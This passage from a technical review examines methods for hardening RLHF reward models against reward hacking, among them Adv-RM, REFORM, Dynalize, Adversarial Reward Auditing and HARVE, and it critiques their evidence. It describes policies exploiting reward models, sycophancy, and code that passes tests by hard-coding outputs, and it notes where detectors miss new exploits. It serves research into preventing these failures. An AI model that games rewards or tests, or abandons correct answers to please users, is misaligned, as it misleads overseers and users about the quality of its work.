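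Bukharin and colleagues add these adversarial responses to the training data as rejected ones without anyone reading them. They treat the responses as bad because the two reward models disagree about them, an assumption they checked in a synthetic test where a larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among adversarial ones. They therefore keep only responses whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal, and pair each with one of the starting model's better responses. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

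The labels seem mostly right. Human annotators judged 50 pairs of responses for each of three leading reward models, and the attack counted as successful if they preferred the response that the target model had scored lower. It succeeded on 100% of pairs for a 27B Skywork model, 83% for a 70B Nemotron model and 79% for a 340B Nemotron model, so about a fifth of the "bad" responses for the largest model were not clearly worse. The method also can't find responses that both reward models wrongly score highly, which could well happen when both were trained on the same data.

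In RLHF with real preference data, policies trained with the hardened 8B reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In the synthetic test, hardening improved the best policy only slightly, so its main benefit is delaying the decline in quality. Two rounds of hardening raised total compute from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse.

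RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes responses to other prompts and adds them to the training data as rejected answers to the current one, rather than searching for failures. The label is easy to justify because an answer to a different question is almost always worse, however well written. This should stop the reward model from giving much credit for qualities unrelated to the prompt, such as confident phrasing or neat formatting.

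Bukharin and colleagues found RRM a strong baseline in RLHF, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM. However, all 128 of their attempts to attack an ordinary reward model with unrelated responses failed. The model already ranked pairs containing unrelated responses correctly, so RRM probably helps by changing how much each quality contributes to the score rather than by correcting wrong rankings.

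**REFORM.** Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for errors in both directions: good responses that score too low and bad ones that score too high. To find the second kind, they train a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it writes bad responses. At each step they take its five most likely next tokens and choose the one with the highest value of

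$$r(\text{text so far}+\text{token})+\alpha\log\pi(\text{token})$$

The second term keeps the text fluent. Suppose one token would bring the reward to 1.2 and has a probability of 0.6, while another would bring it to 1.5 and has a probability of 0.2. With $\alpha=1$ the totals are 0.69 and −0.11, so the likelier token wins. With $\alpha=0.1$ they are 1.15 and 1.34, and the other one does. To find good responses that score too low, the method uses a normally trained policy and minimises the reward instead. (The printed formula for this case still adds the fluency term, which would favour unlikely tokens. It should presumably subtract it.)

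The method labels text by which policy wrote it, so text from the normally trained policy counts as good and text from the reversed one as bad. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check a sample, and suggest that human annotators could check the rest. Some of the "good" responses are odd. In one example, both original responses explain how to attack a bank's computers, and the new preferred response is a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals. Scoring the refusal higher is right for safety, but it also trains the reward model to tolerate garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang respond that a policy which starts out fluent won't drift towards such text, but this makes the method depend on the KL penalty.

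They generate variants for only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expect to influence training most. When they altered the test responses in four ways, the hardened model lost less accuracy on average than an ordinary model or RRM, although it did slightly worse with capitalised words. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which are differences of three and nine pairs out of 512.

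Gemini rated policies trained with REFORM's reward model as slightly less harmful, and they were about as readable. But the reinforcement-learning run used early stopping, so it doesn't show whether the policy would have hacked the reward model in longer training.

The training method in reWordBench penalises a reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and does not need any response to be labelled "bad". Wu and colleagues report that this roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered inputs on one difficult part of RewardBench. When they used the model for alignment, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with those obtained using an ordinary reward model. However, Tamber and colleagues point out that the work did not test the method in RLHF.

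### The unified study's RLHF test

Tamber and colleagues' combined recipe for adversarial training uses typos, token swaps, inserted sentences and embedding shifts. It doesn't use a policy's failures, so it is a good test of whether general robustness helps in RLHF. They trained 3B and 8B Llama policies, each with a reward model built on the same starting model. For each size, they compared the base reward model with versions trained with the combined recipe at medium and high strength, using KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02.

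Reward models can differ in scale, and a policy trained with larger scores would drift further from the starting model. To prevent this, Tamber and colleagues normalised each reward model's scores using the mean and standard deviation of its scores for the starting model's responses to all the training prompts.

Policies tended to drift less per token when trained with the combined reward models than with the base model, and least with the high-strength version. This is consistent with the hardened models offering fewer easy ways to gain reward, but it doesn't by itself show less reward hacking, because a less informative reward model could also reduce drift.

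The quality comparison covers only the 8B policies. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, compared pairs of responses to 1,774 prompts from WildBench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat models. It compared each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. The table shows how policies trained with the combined reward models performed against those trained with the base reward model.

| Combined training | KL penalty | Wins | Ties | Losses | Mean score difference |
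|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

These gains are small. At medium strength, the hardened model's policy had about four more wins than losses per hundred comparisons with the weaker penalty, and about six more with the stronger one. Excluding ties, it won 52% and 54% of comparisons, respectively. A user would be unlikely to notice the difference in a few conversations.

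The gains look larger relative to RLHF's total improvement. The policy trained with the base reward model had a mean score advantage over the original Llama model of 0.29 with the weaker penalty and 0.21 with the stronger one. With medium combined training, these advantages rose to 0.34 and 0.32.

All four differences from the base reward model are statistically significant, but, as with the robustness results, the test doesn't account for variation between training runs. The four comparisons share one base reward model, so a slightly unlucky training run for that model could explain all four differences.

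It's also unclear whether less reward hacking explains the gains. The advantage was slightly larger with the stronger KL penalty, but if less reward hacking were the cause, it should be larger with the weaker one, which leaves the policy freer to exploit the reward model. The policy trained with the base reward model also did better with the weaker penalty, so there is no sign in these runs that the extra freedom harmed it. The study reports the judge's scores only for the final policies, so they can't show whether quality ever fell during training while the reward rose.

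Better reward model accuracy could explain part of the result at medium strength. It explains the high-strength result less well, because the reward model there had a slightly worse loss on clean data than the base model and only 0.2 points more benchmark accuracy, yet the policy trained with it did just as well. The high-strength result is therefore the study's best evidence that robustness itself helps.

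A single judge can show only which responses that judge prefers. It might favor long or confident answers, and the reported win rates are not adjusted for length. Judges can also disagree sharply about this kind of failure. In Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on the 70B Nemotron model, humans confirmed 83% of the failures, DeepSeek-R1 71%, and Llama 405B only 24%. Gemini 3 Flash may be a better judge, but a second judge and a few hundred human comparisons would make a four-point difference much more convincing.

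### When the policy hacks the retrained model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested whether retraining on known exploits solves reward hacking. They trained a 35B Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling and creative writing, and measured quality on an outside benchmark for each task.

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while quality first improved and then fell. On the counselling benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, the score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Eventually, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A counsellor may reasonably say "Okay" once, so the fault is hard to see in any single response and becomes obvious only across many.

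To make the counselling reward model harder to exploit, Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from responses in an earlier training run. Each preferred response had a high reward and none of the exploits they had identified, while each rejected response contained at least one of those exploits. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 training examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original model.

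The policy hacked the new model too. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones and conclude that a policy will probably find new weaknesses after developers correct the old ones.

Their lists of exploits only partly support this. Both lists include "stacked multi-part questions", under the same name, as well as restating the patient's words before asking a question, explaining the clinical reasons for a technique at length, and offering a menu of possible answers. Some of the others seem new, such as very short, cold sign-offs and asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it.

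The retraining may therefore have failed both by leaving old weaknesses in place and by leaving new ones to find. Better training pairs might fix the old weaknesses but wouldn't necessarily prevent the new ones. Testing the retrained model on held-out pairs that contain the original exploits would help distinguish these failures, but Baldo and colleagues report only its accuracy on the ordinary test set.

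### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{RM}}-0.5\times(\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards, looks for bad habits that seem to earn high scores, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and a penalty is removed once none of the sampled responses triggers it. A response that scores 1.5 but triggers two penalties has a total of 0.5, so it ranks below a plainer response that scores 0.8 and triggers none.

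| | Counselling: peak | Counselling: final | Writing: peak | Writing: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize raises the peak and prevents most of the later decline. The model that proposes the penalties also scores the benchmarks in this table, which could favour Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and Dynalize's advantage late in training was at least as large in both sets of ratings.

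Some of the counselling gain comes from how closely the penalties match the benchmark. The instructions for proposing penalties mention formulaic openings, stacked questions and excessive length, and one of the benchmark's five criteria is whether replies sound natural and avoid templates. Late in training, Dynalize leads by 1.14 points on that criterion and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four, so the improvement goes beyond style.

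The baseline is a reward model without penalties. Comparing the method with a fixed list of penalties written before training would show how much of the benefit comes from updating the list. Updating should matter most for habits that appear late in training, and in counselling the method added six of the 20 penalties after step 150. The method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several responses, and the policy might learn to keep a habit in a form that the checking model misses.

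### A separate detector for exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector before the main RLHF run. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. Meanwhile, a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects one.

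Not everything the Hacker writes is an exploit, so the method needs a rule for choosing bad examples. It looks for responses that outscore the preferred human-labelled response while differing from the rejected one in an unusual direction. To find the usual direction, it subtracts the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's. If $C$ is the cosine between the two directions and $G$ is the excess reward, measured relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, the suspicion score is

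$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

For example, suppose the preferred response scores 2, the rejected response scores 1 and the Hacker's response scores 3, so $G$ is 1. If the cosine is 0.2, $S$ is 0.8. A response that is better in a new way could also get a high $S$, so the label may be wrong.

During RLHF, the method multiplies each reward by the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, raised to a power of 2 or 3. In one test, the Auditor's probability averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With a power of 2, a reward of 0.9 would shrink to about 0.71 for a typical genuine response and 0.04 for a typical exploit. This works only if rewards are positive, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would raise an exploit's reward. Since an ordinary reward model's zero point is arbitrary, developers would first have to adjust the scale so that rewards are positive.

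The table gives Beigi and colleagues' results for an 8B Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
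| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same Hacker. The Auditor's advantage over it more likely comes from having exploit detection as its only task, or from long training against the Hacker, than from continuous checking. Beigi and colleagues credit continuous checking, and argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can get round. But a reward model also checks every response, and the Auditor doesn't change during the main RLHF run either, so it can't learn about new exploits.

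The Auditor also works less well on unfamiliar exploits. Detection carried over well between sycophancy and excessive length, with an AUC of 0.75–0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55–0.62 between either of these and code gaming. (AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5.) The Auditor might therefore do little to stop a policy that finds a new kind of exploit.

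### Editing the last layer

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes a reward model without further training. It edits only the final linear layer, which multiplies the last hidden vector $h$ by a fixed vector $w$. The method finds directions in $h$ associated with successful exploits and reduces their influence on $w$.

To find a direction, it takes pairs in which the exploit outscores the good response, subtracts the good response's hidden vector from the exploit's, and averages the results. If $P$ projects a vector onto the space of these directions, the edit is

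$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw$$

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of $\alpha$. Let $w=(3,4)$, so that a good response at $(0,2)$ scores 8 and an exploit at $(2,2)$ scores 14. The two differ only along the first axis, which is the exploit direction. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes this direction completely, so the vector becomes $(0,4)$ and both responses score 8. Setting $\alpha=1.25$ gives $(-0.75,4)$, which penalises the exploit and lowers its score to 6.5, while the good response still scores 8. Liu and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models, so HARVE penalises the exploit directions in all of them.

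The pairs come from RewardHackBench, a new benchmark of 1,203 good responses matched with exploits. About two thirds cover law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, GPT-5-mini added one specific flaw to each, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, and law students reviewed the results. This process gives the "bad" label a firmer basis than the automatic methods do. The two versions are almost the same length. Removing caveats was especially effective. One 3B reward model scored the response with the caveat higher in only 21% of those pairs.

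On the types of flaw it targeted, HARVE raised accuracy by an average of 21.1 percentage points over the original models and 13.7 over the better of two fine-tuned versions. It needed only about 20 training pairs per type, and used only those that had fooled the model. Liu and colleagues say that accuracy on the other types improved for all eight models, but their results show small falls for three. Scores on the hardest part of RM-Bench rose for seven of the eight, though this isn't an independent test because they also used RM-Bench to choose $\alpha$.

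The HARVE paper does not test the edited models in RLHF. Its benchmark measures whether a model ranks a fixed exploit below a good response, but a policy trained against the model could learn to exploit directions that the edit leaves unchanged. Because HARVE is fast, developers could collect new exploits during a run and edit the layer again within minutes, although nobody has tested this yet.

### Can one round of hardening be enough?

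A reward model's score can be thought of as true quality plus an error, and optimisation favours responses with the highest total. Suppose a policy can reach four exploits that gain 5, 4, 3 and 2 points of undeserved reward. If hardening removes the two largest, the policy can still gain 3 points instead of 5, though it will probably take longer to find an exploit.

The KL penalty can discourage the policy from using some of the remaining exploits. If reaching them adds more to the penalty than to the reward, training does not favor them, and one round could be enough for that run. With a weaker penalty, the same exploits might add more reward than penalty, and a longer run gives the policy more time to find them.

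Tamber and colleagues hardened their reward models once and got slightly better policies after about 640 steps, with no clear evidence of hacking in either group. Bukharin and colleagues kept training useful for two to three times as long. Baldo and colleagues' policy hacked its retrained reward model within 200 steps, on a task where narrow patterns such as repeated phrasing earned high scores. The studies use different models, tasks and learning rates, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

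Repeating adversarial training helps only if each round finds new failures. After two rounds, Bukharin and colleagues' attack no longer worked, and further rounds brought little benefit. The model may have had few serious weaknesses left, or the attack may have kept finding similar examples. The second explanation is plausible because they note that the attack's examples are not very diverse. Attacking the hardened model with a different method, such as REFORM's guided decoding, would be a better test than repeating the attack it was trained to resist.
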